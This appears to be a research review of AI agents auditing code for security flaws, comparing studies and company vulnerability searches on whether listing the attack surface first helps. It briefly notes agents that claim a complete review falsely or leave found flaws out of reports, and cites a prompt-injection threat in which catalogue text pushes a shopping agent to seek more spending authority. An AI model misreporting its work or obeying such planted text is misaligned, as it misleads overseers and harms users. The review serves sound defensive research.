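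The researchers planted defects in the code, keeping only those a model could spot when given just the relevant files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Real codebases also contain defects that are hard to recognise even after reading the relevant lines, so these results may overstate the share of misses caused by unread code.

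In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six models to delegate work to subagents, helper agents that each take part of the job. Requiring delegation raised the average share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. This is better evidence that coverage matters, because the researchers controlled whether the models delegated. But subagents also add effort and look at each part afresh, so wider reading may not explain the whole improvement.

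### Functions the agents didn't recognise

Li and colleagues tested 11 tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. The tools were two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6), five specialised tools built around language models, and four conventional scanners. The agents' instructions specified the type of flaw to look for, so the study can't show how often an agent fails to consider a type.

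These are the agents' results on the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities:

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Found by Codex | Found by Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory the program never releases (a leak) | 50 | 34 | 40 |
| Memory the program uses after releasing it | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| Use of a pointer that points to nothing | 35 | 22 | 16 |
| Total | 110 | 66 | 65 |
| Total warnings | | 163 | 244 |

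The two agents' combined recall was 59.55%, while the best of the other tools, a conventional scanner called CodeQL, found 15 of the 110 listed flaws. The agents' combined precision was 32.19%, but the real figure is probably higher because warnings about real but unlisted flaws counted as false alarms. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between the agents mean little.

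They attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 to a combination of incomplete modelling and incomplete exploration. Incomplete modelling means the agent doesn't recognise a function that matters, such as a project's own function for reserving memory. Incomplete exploration means the agent knows about the function but doesn't examine the place where the program misuses it.

The flaws that agents missed tended to involve larger files. In one example, a program reserves memory with a function called nlmsg_new and returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched for likely function names, but neither picked out nlmsg_new in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Kawakoya and colleagues saw a similar pattern. For 21 vulnerabilities in files of at least 5,000 lines, their unguided agent reported the right file 14 times but the right function only once.

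Li and colleagues then gave the agents the exact names of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. The names recovered 11 of Codex's 16 missed leaks and 8 of Claude Code's 10, which suggests that unrecognised functions were the larger cause, at least for leaks. The test doesn't fully separate the two causes, because a list of names also shows an agent where to look. Higher recall also doesn't show whether false alarms rose.

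The researchers knew which names to supply, but an auditor would have to compile the list. Two of the specialised tools compile such a list for Java. IRIS goes through every function that the project imports or defines and has a language model label the ones that matter. LLMDFA has a model predict the relevant functions from a few examples, and its predictions tend to resemble the examples more than they reflect the project. With GPT-5.4, IRIS found 6 of the 39 flaws that both tools cover and LLMDFA found 1.

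Codex, using the same model, found 16 of those 39 without having to go through every function first. The tool that enumerated did better than the tool that guessed, but an agent free to explore beat both. The tools differ in what they do after making the list, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing. Of all 155 Java flaws, Codex found 64% and Claude Code found 82%.

Incomplete exploration causes false alarms as well as misses. Li and colleagues ran the tools on 24 current projects, or parts of projects, and classified the warnings. About 9% of Codex's warnings for C and C++ and 32% of those for Java were false, compared with 74% and 82% of Claude Code's. Codex did most of the classifying, including of its own warnings, but 94% of the labels that people checked were right. Of Claude Code's 103 false alarms, 20 came from failing to follow the code across functions or files.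 In one, it reported a memory leak in a function whose caller later released the memory.

### Finding both ends of a vulnerability

VulnGym has 408 vulnerability entries, drawn from 184 published security advisories for 23 repositories. Each one marks an entry point that an outsider can reach, a critical operation where the flaw takes effect, and the trace of code that connects them. To succeed, an agent must place both the entry point and the critical operation in the right file and within five lines of the marked location.

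The agent also receives the advisory's title and description, so the task is closer to locating a reported flaw than to discovering one. Even so, agents did poorly on the 31 advisories with the longest traces. Ji and colleagues tried three models in three harnesses. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, succeeded on 7 of the 31 advisories (23%) and found 7 of their 46 entries (15%). The researchers didn't test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might well do better.

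They sorted 347 failures by how much the agent got right:

| What the agent located | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither end in the right file | 93 | 26.8% |
| At least one end in the right file, but neither at the right line | 103 | 29.7% |
| The critical operation but not the entry point | 80 | 23.1% |
| The entry point but not the critical operation | 32 | 9.2% |
| No usable answer | 39 | 11.2% |

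In 62% of the failures, the agent named the right file for at least one end of the vulnerability. A list of files would not have been enough in those cases, though a list of functions or entry points might have helped in some. The classification uses the agent's answers, so an agent in the first row may have opened the right file and dismissed it. The five-line rule is also strict, so an agent could understand a flaw but fail by pointing to a different part of the same function.

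Ji and colleagues also gave agents either the entry point or the critical operation of a vulnerability and asked for the other. The best combination located 19% of the entry points when given the critical operation, and the best in the reverse task located 30% of the critical operations. Even when given both, agents recovered only 31% to 54% of the marked steps in between.

Agents' trouble with entry points is a bad sign for enumeration-first review, because a list of the attack surface consists largely of entry points. If an agent can't find the way in even when given the dangerous line, its own list may well be incomplete. Listing all the ways into a program may be easier, though, than working out which of them lead to a particular operation.

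### Exploration led by a hypothesis

An agent can also choose what to read next based on a flaw it suspects. In Sun and Meng (2026), *DREA*, a planning agent reads a function, hypothesizes what could go wrong and asks a cheaper exploring agent for evidence. The explorer searches the repository and reports back, and the planner revises its hypothesis. They typically repeat this about ten times before the planner gives a verdict.

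One of Sun and Meng's examples closely resembles the missing permission check on the recruitment site. The function `publish` checked whether the user had permission to publish, but not whether they could publish that specific draft. The function looks safe by itself. The explorer exposed the flaw by finding both that similar functions passed the draft to the permission check and that the default policy allowed any user to publish.

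Sun and Meng tested DREA on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their fixed versions. Given only the function, three models judged both versions correctly in 19% to 26% of pairs, about the 25% expected from random guessing. With DREA, the figures rose to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 34% for GLM-4.7 and 30% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's recall rose by 11 points and its false positive rate by 3, while GLM-4.7's recall rose by 5 points and its false positive rate fell by 5, so the models weren't simply flagging more code. By contrast, the alarming prompts in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* raised recall and false positives almost equally.

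To find out what produced the gain, Sun and Meng compared four set-ups using DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Set-up | Recall | False positive rate | Both versions judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function only | 39% | 32% | 19% |
| Whole file, no searching | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| One agent that explores and judges | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| DREA's planner and explorer | 80% | 45% | 42% |

Giving one agent access to the whole repository greatly raised recall but raised false alarms nearly as much. Sun and Meng think the raw code overloaded the agent, which read about five times as much text as DREA's planner did. Reading more code may therefore help only if something picks out the relevant parts.

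The comparison is weaker evidence that hypotheses themselves help, because the single agent could form them too and no set-up replaced them with a list. DREA's explorer also ran on a different model, which may account for part of the difference. DREA starts with a function that someone has already chosen, so it doesn't have to decide where in the codebase to begin. A list could supply those starting points, and hypotheses could then guide the investigation of each one.

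More exploration didn't reliably lead to better verdicts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA used 37% more text on the vulnerable functions it missed than on those it caught. Its explanation matched the documented flaw for only 36 of the 80 it caught. Sun and Meng conclude that the main obstacle is how well the models reason about security. That fits their results, but it partly reflects their test, which removes much of the search.

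### What a fuller list could prevent

Agents miss some of these flaws because they never look at the code that contains them. A list of files might have prompted the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests to open the ones they skipped, since the files were few and short. Someone would have to compare the finished list with the log of what the agent read, because an agent that falsely claims a complete review could also tick off a file it never opened.

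In a very large project, no agent could work through such a list in one session. At 15 files per session, opening each of 5,000 files once would take more than 330 sessions. The list would have to put the most important items first, and whoever ranked them could again leave the flaw near the bottom.

Listing should also help with functions that the agent doesn't recognise, if the list comes from the code and not from the agent's memory. A program can extract the name of every function in a project, including nlmsg_new, although someone still has to work out what each one does. Listing the protections that each entry point needs might help with missing checks. DREA did badly on these. For one category of access-control flaw, it judged at most 20% of pairs correctly with any model, although the category contained only a few pairs.

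A list would help less with flaws that depend on connecting several pieces of code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight agents reviewed proposed code changes. Their combined recall was 69.6% when one file was enough to explain the flaw and 38.5% when the explanation involved five or more. An agent that checks files one at a time could read all five and still miss how they interact. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes an agent auditing the Linux kernel that found both the code handling a timeout and the code releasing a block of memory, but never connected them. In other runs, agents found a flaw but left it out of the final report. Requiring a written verdict for every item on the list might prevent such omissions.

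Auditors would also still misjudge some of the code they read. Claude Code missed one memory leak because it saw a line that released the memory, but the function returned before reaching that line. In Smyth and colleagues' review of mathematical proofs, models that approved a faulty proof restated the bad step in its correct form, as if they had read the proof they expected. Adding an item to a checklist is unlikely to correct either mistake.

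Fixing poor coverage can also reveal a different problem. RepoAudit, one of the specialised tools, missed 108 C and C++ flaws, and Li and colleagues attributed every miss to incomplete modelling or exploration. When they gave the tool the exact names of the memory functions, it found 24 of the 50 leaks, up from none. It still missed the other 26, mainly because its descriptions of the paths through the code were incomplete or its later stages couldn't read them.

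## Does an AI auditor do better with a list to work through first?

Li and colleagues gave RepoAudit the right function names, but an auditor that lists the attack surface first has to write the list itself and then judge every entry, and it could do either badly. The most detailed evidence on judging comes from *Trusting the Tool*, in which Liu and Gao gave language models notes about a piece of code and measured how the models' verdicts changed.

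### A checklist that produced more "safe" verdicts

Liu and Gao wrote a program that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, such as reading from an array, dividing, or releasing memory. For each operation, the program records what the code has already checked and what it doesn't guarantee. For example, it might record that the function makes sure an index isn't negative but sets no upper limit on it.

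In a pilot, one model, deepseek-chat, reviewed 30 pairs of functions from PrimeVul. The model got a pair right only if it flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one.

| How the model audited | Pairs judged correctly (of 30) |
| --- | --- |
| Step by step, without notes | 10 |
| With the notes | 11 |
| With the notes as a checklist of items to settle | 5–6 |
| With a second look at its verdict in light of the concerns | 9 |

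The checklist lowered the score because the model called more functions safe after working through the items. People might do the same after finishing a checklist, although the reviewers in *Less is More* showed no clear sign of it. Liu and Gao also read the model's answers and found that its statements about particular lines were almost always correct. Its mistakes were omissions and poor judgements, and in several cases it abandoned its own correct judgement because of a note.

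This is a very small test of a single model. Random guessing would get seven or eight of the 30 pairs right, so the initial score of 10 was only slightly better than chance. Even if the drop to 5 came from five pairs going from right to wrong and none going the other way, chance would produce a change that one-sided about 6% of the time.

The checklist also may not have made the model worse at telling the two versions apart. A model that flags half of all functions at random gets 25% of pairs right, while one that flags a fifth gets only 16%. Flagging fewer functions could therefore explain much of the drop.

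The pilot also tested a checklist where it was least likely to help. The model was already given the whole function, so the checklist couldn't lead it to code it would otherwise have skipped. On the recruitment site, this would be like listing every operation in the upload page for the auditor when the unexamined flaw was in the preview program.

### True notes made little difference

The main study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. Liu and Gao put the notes beside the code for reference and varied whether the notes were relevant and true. They did not test the checklist again.

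Showing the model every true note raised accuracy by two percentage points in each of the two DeepSeek configurations tested this way, with confidence intervals from about three points worse to seven points better. Notes about only the operations affected by the fix raised accuracy by six points in one configuration and four in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. Notes about other operations had no effect.

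Liu and Gao think the relevant notes helped slightly by pointing the model to the right operation, since the model could already see everything the notes described. This is a modest reason to expect listing to help, because an auditor with a whole codebase needs pointers much more. But most entries on a list of the attack surface will be unrelated to any flaw, and irrelevant entries did not help in this study.

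When the model first audited the function without the true notes and then reconsidered its verdict with them, its accuracy was five points higher than when it saw all the notes from the start. This is roughly the reverse of enumeration-first review, and it suggests that a list may work better after the auditor has formed a view. However, Liu and Gao tried this with one model on the data they used to develop their methods, and never confirmed it on new functions.

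### When an entry vouches for the code

Some notes were deliberately false, either describing a check that didn't exist (a false assurance) or denying one that did (a false alarm). One false assurance cited line 12 as the place where the code checked an index, but that line only returned an error value. Liu and Gao compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations in the same functions.

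| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, with true notes and with false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, with true notes and with false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-chat | 75% and 64% | 67% and 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% and 90% | 37% and 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% and 83% | 29% and 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% and 87% | 31% and 39% |

False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and in two of these models they significantly raised it. The model would go to the operation, find the check that was missing according to the note, and clear the function. False assurances had less consistent effects. The drop for deepseek-chat was statistically significant, but the one for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions. The other two models flagged most functions whatever the notes contained, so they had less room to be misled. On a later set of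 functions, though, false assurances cut qwen-plus's detection from 89% to 78%.

Liu and Gao then recorded their prediction before testing seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 points. On average, false assurances moved the seven models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

A change in how readily models flag problems explains most of the results in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, but it wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would make models follow both kinds of false note about equally. The difference is probably that a model can check a claim about line 12 by reading that line, but can't check whether the author is a junior developer.

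The models didn't check both kinds of claim equally often, though. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. To find out whether it couldn't spot false assurances or just didn't check them, Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had missed the false assurances mostly because it hadn't checked them.

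Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because refuting an alarm requires finding one check, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that no such check exists. In the 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim in 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

A list may discourage checking if its entries include assurances. Suppose the auditor of the recruitment site writes "file store: protected by a size limit". A model that reads this entry later may move on without checking the limit.

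### Checking each entry separately

One remedy is to write every assurance as a claim to verify. Liu and Gao picked this wording as the best of four on one set of functions, where it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance.

Moving the check into a separate request worked better. The model first had to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quote the code that settled it. It then did the audit in a second request, which listed the refuted claims under a heading with the instruction not to rely on them. Liu and Gao fixed this method and their analysis in advance, then ran the method once on new functions.

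With a list to work through first, deepseek-chat caught 66% of the vulnerable functions instead of 54% when the notes contained false assurances, and it caught no fewer when the notes were true. qwen-plus caught 84% instead of 78% with false assurances, and its rate fell by about five percentage points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

The method doubles the number of requests, although the first one is short. In development, listing the refuted claims for the model raised detection by 13 points, compared with 6 points when they were silently removed.

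These results are reasonable grounds for having an AI auditor justify each "safe" entry with a quotation from the code, in a step separate from the final verdict. They don't show that the auditor should write the list in the first place. Liu and Gao tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and ran most of the models they did test without reasoning, so the size of the effect in the leading models is unknown.

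### Naming the right rule

A list might help more when the auditor would never have considered the problem without it. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two models looked for rule violations in finance tasks that each contained two defects. Naming the relevant rule raised recall for that violation from 30% to 83% in deepseek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% in glm-5.

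Extra attempts alone helped much less. Taking the majority verdict from three attempts raised deepseek-v4-pro's recall to 50% and didn't clearly change glm-5's. Counting a violation as found if any of the three attempts reported it would have given deepseek-v4-pro a recall of 88%, but under that rule extra guesses can raise recall and never lower it.

The gain from naming the rule is impressive, but the hint was always right, as in Neef and colleagues' tests. A real list would include many rules that nobody had broken. The study didn't report precision for these tests, so the models may have flagged a violation partly because the prompt named the rule.

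### How much of the threat list an AI can write

In practice, an AI auditor would have to write its own list. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model writes such a list for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf.

The researchers first made their own catalogue of 48 threats. They divided a transaction into five phases, identified five ways to deploy the protocol, and used MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for systems of AI agents, to look for threats. In one threat, a dishonest merchant puts text in its product catalogue that leads the shopping agent to request more spending authority than the user wanted.

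They then used STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model write a STRIDE threat list from a system description. They ran it with GPT-5.3 once for each of the five deployments and got 124 threats. GPT-5.5 then compared each threat in the catalogue with all 124. A full match had to cover the affected part of the system, what went wrong, the effect on security and any conditions that mattered. A partial match captured the main failure but missed some protocol-specific detail.

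| Kind of threat | In the catalogue | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading an agent about what the user wants | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Making the wrong party appear to have authorised something | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Getting the system to trust bad software or servers | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Reusing or mixing up the state of a transaction | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
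| Hiding who was responsible | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT covered two-thirds of the threats in the catalogue at least partly, and 40% fully. Coverage was lowest for threats that hide who was responsible, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six types. That group had only seven threats, so this could be chance, but it fits the student experiments, where teams given a category still missed most of its threats.

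The match count could be too low or too high. Aviv and colleagues checked all 32 positive matches by hand and downgraded one from full to partial, but they did not check the 16 misses against the generated threats in the same way. Two outside security specialists reviewed those 16 only to decide whether they were valid and different from the matched threats, and concluded that all of them were. Any match that GPT-5.5 overlooked would therefore still count as a miss. On the other hand, the catalogue and STRIDE-GPT used the same description of the protocol's phases and security properties, which may have increased their overlap.

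All 124 generated threats matched something in the catalogue. That is reassuring about the catalogue, but it means the AI's list added nothing the researchers had left out. With only one run per deployment, we can't tell whether further runs would have found some of the missing 16.

### Threat lists scored against known flaws

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for an expert catalogue by using two applications deliberately built with flaws. They compared Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which uses a fixed library of threats, with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5. They gave neither tool the list of flaws.

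| Application | Tool and input | Known flaws covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with the data flow diagram | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 |

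Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA results covered all ten. A model can draw on knowledge that isn't in the library, which should help when a system contains something new.

The two AI-written lists covered 58 flaws when merged, so the first must have covered six that the second missed, and the second four that the first missed. Adding documentation therefore changed which flaws the tool's list covered as well as how many. A team that stopped after one list could not have known which flaws that list missed.

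These figures are much higher than the student teams' 36% recall, but they measure an easier task. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible, so an auditor would still have to find the flaw in the code.

Adamov and colleagues also did not count false positives, because they held that a threat can be worth considering even if the application has no matching flaw. That is fair for threat modelling, but an auditor has to investigate every entry, and a long enough list could cover nearly everything. GPT-5 may have seen these public applications in training, though the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk.

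The researchers also prepared the architecture and data flow diagrams themselves, so the test can't show how well either tool works when a diagram leaves out a component, such as the recruitment site's backup store.

### Measures that can't show completeness

Grofsky (2025) tested another tool, AegisShield, on 15 published case studies in which experts had identified 243 threats. Grofsky ran the tool 30 times per case, and each run produced exactly three threats for each STRIDE type, or 18 in all. The runs produced 8,100 threats in total.

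Grofsky compared each expert threat with 90 threats of the same type from the tool, using a program that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The average score was 0.51, and about 7% of the comparisons reached the threshold of 0.7. Two different tampering threats should get a low score, so the low average isn't strong evidence against the tool. But the test for success was very lenient, because a run needed only one threat to reach the threshold. Most runs succeeded in every case study.

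In one case study, which had 32 expert threats, a run could succeed by matching one of them and missing the other 31. AegisShield always covered all six STRIDE types, but only because Grofsky had set it to produce three threats of each type. It therefore produced 18 threats for every system, simple or complex, while experts found between 10 and 32. The length of such a list is not a reliable guide to the size of the attack surface.

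In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight small models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE types applied to each, so the models didn't have to think of any threats themselves. The best of 52 combinations of model and settings identified 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones.

Recall alone is misleading here too, as the results for one of the smallest models show. It gave usable answers for five of the six threats and selected 29 of the 30 possible labels for them, which gave it 100% recall and 45% precision. A model can therefore fill in a STRIDE chart without discriminating between its cells. None of the eight models ever indicated that it was unsure. All had 8 billion parameters or fewer and belonged to the now-old Llama 3 family, so Pourhanifeh and colleagues' results are weak evidence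 of what current leading models can do.

### Audits with a stage removed

The most direct test would be to remove only the listing or threat-modelling stage from an AI security audit and measure what changes. A literature search found no such ablation. Researchers have removed other stages, and some of those results are relevant.

The closest work is *SCRUTINEER* (2025), which describes a system that finds where smart contracts misuse reusable components. One of its agents first builds a knowledge base about the components, and later stages use it to look for violations. Without the knowledge base, recall was 57% and precision was 56%. Two other versions kept the knowledge base but omitted a later stage, and both had a recall of 84%.

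Those percentages fit a test with 51 violations. In that case, the version without the knowledge base found 29 of them in 52 reports, and the version without the similarity checker found 43 in 91 reports. The additional 39 reports would then have contained 14 more real violations, a worthwhile gain for a security team despite the extra work of reviewing them.

This result gives some support to the idea of gathering material before judging, but the knowledge base is more than a list. It may give the later stages information they would otherwise lack, so removing it takes away knowledge as well as a step. The result also concerns components the researchers had already decided to examine, so it can't show whether a system would notice a part of the attack surface that nobody had mentioned.

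Examples of known flaws were less useful in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026). Several AI agents judged 100 vulnerable and 102 fixed Python samples, using retrieved examples that resembled the code. Removing the examples raised recall from 82.7% to 92.0%, but also raised the false positive rate from 85.0% to 94.1%. The examples had made the agents less likely to flag code, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from fixed code. The researchers suggest that the agents tied their analysis to familiar patterns and missed flaws that didn't match, which is one way a list could become a new frame.

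The same study found that a security agent working alone had a recall of 65.7%, well below that of the full group, whose agents looked for different things. But the system flagged a sample whenever any agent did, so adding agents could only raise recall. The full group still flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code.

More often, researchers remove the stage that checks findings. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), removing the verifier raised the detection rate from 79% to 92% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the verifier had been discarding some real flaws. Removing it also let through many more false alarms. With Claude Haiku 4.5, precision fell from 51% to 14%, or from about one false report for every real one to about six.

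*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) ran a similar test on one public practice target, with an AI agent that looks for ways to attack a system. Removing the checking stage lowered precision but made no statistically significant difference to recall. With or without the stage, the agent repeatedly found several of the same main types of vulnerability, so the stage mostly affected what the agent reported.

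A thorough list will probably give an auditor more suspected flaws to sort through, so its value depends partly on how well the auditor checks them. If a system with both a listing stage and a checking stage does well, the result alone doesn't show which stage was responsible. This makes products such as OpenAI's Codex Security harder to assess, because the threat model is only one part of the process.

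## What do the large AI vulnerability searches show about listing first?

Several companies, including OpenAI, have described how they ran very large searches for vulnerabilities. None reported running the same search with and without listing the attack surface first. But they divided the work in different ways, so we can compare what each division would cover. These companies sell or use the tools they describe, and they mostly report what went well.

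### One file for each agent

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own researchers had spent several weeks using the model to search for vulnerabilities.

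Each agent got a program, its source code and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, formed a suspicion and ran the program to test that suspicion. It then either filed a bug report or stated that it had found nothing.

The researchers told each agent to focus on a different file so that hundreds of agents wouldn't find the same flaw. They first had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down. A final agent then judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which filtered out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

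This list of files comes from the project itself, so it would include the recruitment site's forgotten backup code. The preview program would probably get a high rating, because it reads strangers' files. The weak point is the rating, which Claude gives before any agent has investigated the file.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

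They also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let outsiders take full control of some servers. They conclude that models can search essentially every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. That is a good argument for listing places first, since the list includes files that human auditors' framing had led them to skip. However, they don't report how agents would have done if they had chosen their own files.

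Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In 98%, the two ratings were within one level. These figures give some evidence of how well the model judged the flaws it reported, but they don't measure how many it missed. The researchers sent their most severe findings for review, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

### Files that people chose

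Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, describes a similar search with a more selective list. Each agent looked for bugs in one Firefox file. Mozilla used both human judgement and automated signals to choose which files and functions to search.

The brief could also include a threat. Firefox runs the content of websites in a restricted process, or sandbox, and in its first experiments Mozilla asked agents to find ways to escape from it. The agents could assume that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process, and they could change Firefox's code as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandbox. These rules amounted to a trust boundary and directed the agents to flaws that fuzzing rarely finds, including one that depended on how far a privileged process should trust an image it receives.

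An agent also had to build a test case and run it to show that a bug was real. Mozilla's earlier audits, with models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, had analysed the code without running it and produced too many false positives to be used widely.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The widely reported figure of 271 covers only the bugs that Mythos Preview found and that were fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally. Roughly a third of those 111 were found by Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third by other models in the same system, and a third by techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423, or 73%.

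Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with objects that privileged code relied on, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to prevent this. Mozilla's logs also contained many failed attempts by agents to use the same route. A count of bugs would have left out these attempts, which show that the agents considered that threat.

### A threat model before the scan

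OpenAI's Codex Security, launched in March 2026, comes closest of these three searches to enumeration-first review. OpenAI says the system reads a repository and writes a threat model covering what the software does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. It then searches for vulnerabilities using the threat model as context, tests the findings in an isolated environment where possible, and proposes fixes.

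According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model lists entry points and untrusted inputs, trust boundaries, assumptions about logins and permissions, and sensitive data or privileged actions. It also lists the areas the team wants reviewed first. If the findings miss an area users care about, or appear in unexpected places, OpenAI advises them to edit the threat model before changing anything else.

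This advice works when the team knows what is missing. The owners of the recruitment site could notice that no findings concerned the download page and add a line about it, but they wouldn't notice that findings about a forgotten backup store were missing. Codex Security writes its first draft from the code, so the draft might well mention the store, but only if the system identifies the copying as important.

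Editing the list can also bring back the brief's emphasis. A team worried about malicious uploads could put uploads first and leave permissions out. When a user changes the severity of a finding, Codex Security can use that feedback to refine the threat model. This should make later findings more relevant to the team, but if the team wrongly dismisses one kind of flaw, its feedback could lead the system to focus less on that kind.

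During 30 days of testing with outside customers, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to code). It reported 10,561 high-severity findings and 792 critical ones, about one critical finding per 1,500 commits. OpenAI says the false positive rate fell by more than half during the trial. But OpenAI had improved several parts of the system by then, and it published no results for a version without the threat model.

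### Places without threats

Dividing a search by file lists the places to check without listing the threats to check for. An agent assigned to the recruitment site's download page could spend its whole run looking for ways to corrupt memory, find none, and report that the file is safe. Its instructions would not have told it to check who is allowed to read a CV.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search of more than fifty of the company's own repositories using Mythos Preview. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. In the search, one agent first reads a repository and sends helpers into each part of it. Together they write a document that covers the entry points, trust boundaries and likely attack surface, and they create the first queue of tasks. Each task pairs one type of attack with one place, much like a cell in a STRIDE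 chart. About fifty agents work through the queue at a time.

The four searches compare as follows:

| Search | Places on the list | Threats on the list | Who writes the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues | Every file, in order of rating | None | The model |
| Mozilla | Selected files and functions | Sandbox escapes in the first experiments | People, helped by automated signals |
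| OpenAI | Entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data | Only those that users add as priorities | The model, then the users |
| Cloudflare | Entry points, trust boundaries, subsystems | One type of attack for each task | The model |

Cloudflare adopted this design after first asking a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository. The agent tended to lose focus. Cloudflare estimated that one session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent of the attack surface before the agent's context window filled up. Narrow tasks gave better findings. These impressions deserve some weight because they come from experienced engineers, but Cloudflare published no counts for the two approaches.

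Cloudflare's engineers also noticed that the model drifted towards types of attack that had already worked. An auditor can therefore pick up a new frame partway through an audit, even if the brief was neutral. To counter this, Cloudflare has its agents flag the areas they touched but did not cover thoroughly, and sends those areas back for another pass. This relies on agents recognising and reporting what they skipped, which the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often failed to do.

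Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, it offers customers' security teams a threat model builder that maps a codebase, identifies likely targets and prioritises the model's work. Anthropic evidently thinks these steps are worthwhile, but the update doesn't measure how much they add.

### Flaws that a tool can confirm

A search also has a frame if it favours flaws that are easy to prove. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They give four reasons. Most critical software is written in languages that allow these errors. The easy ones have already gone, so the rest are a good test of a model. The researchers had long experience with memory errors. A tool called AddressSanitizer can also report these errors as a program runs.

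The tool greatly improves precision. An earlier model found 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, after several hundred runs costing about $10,000.

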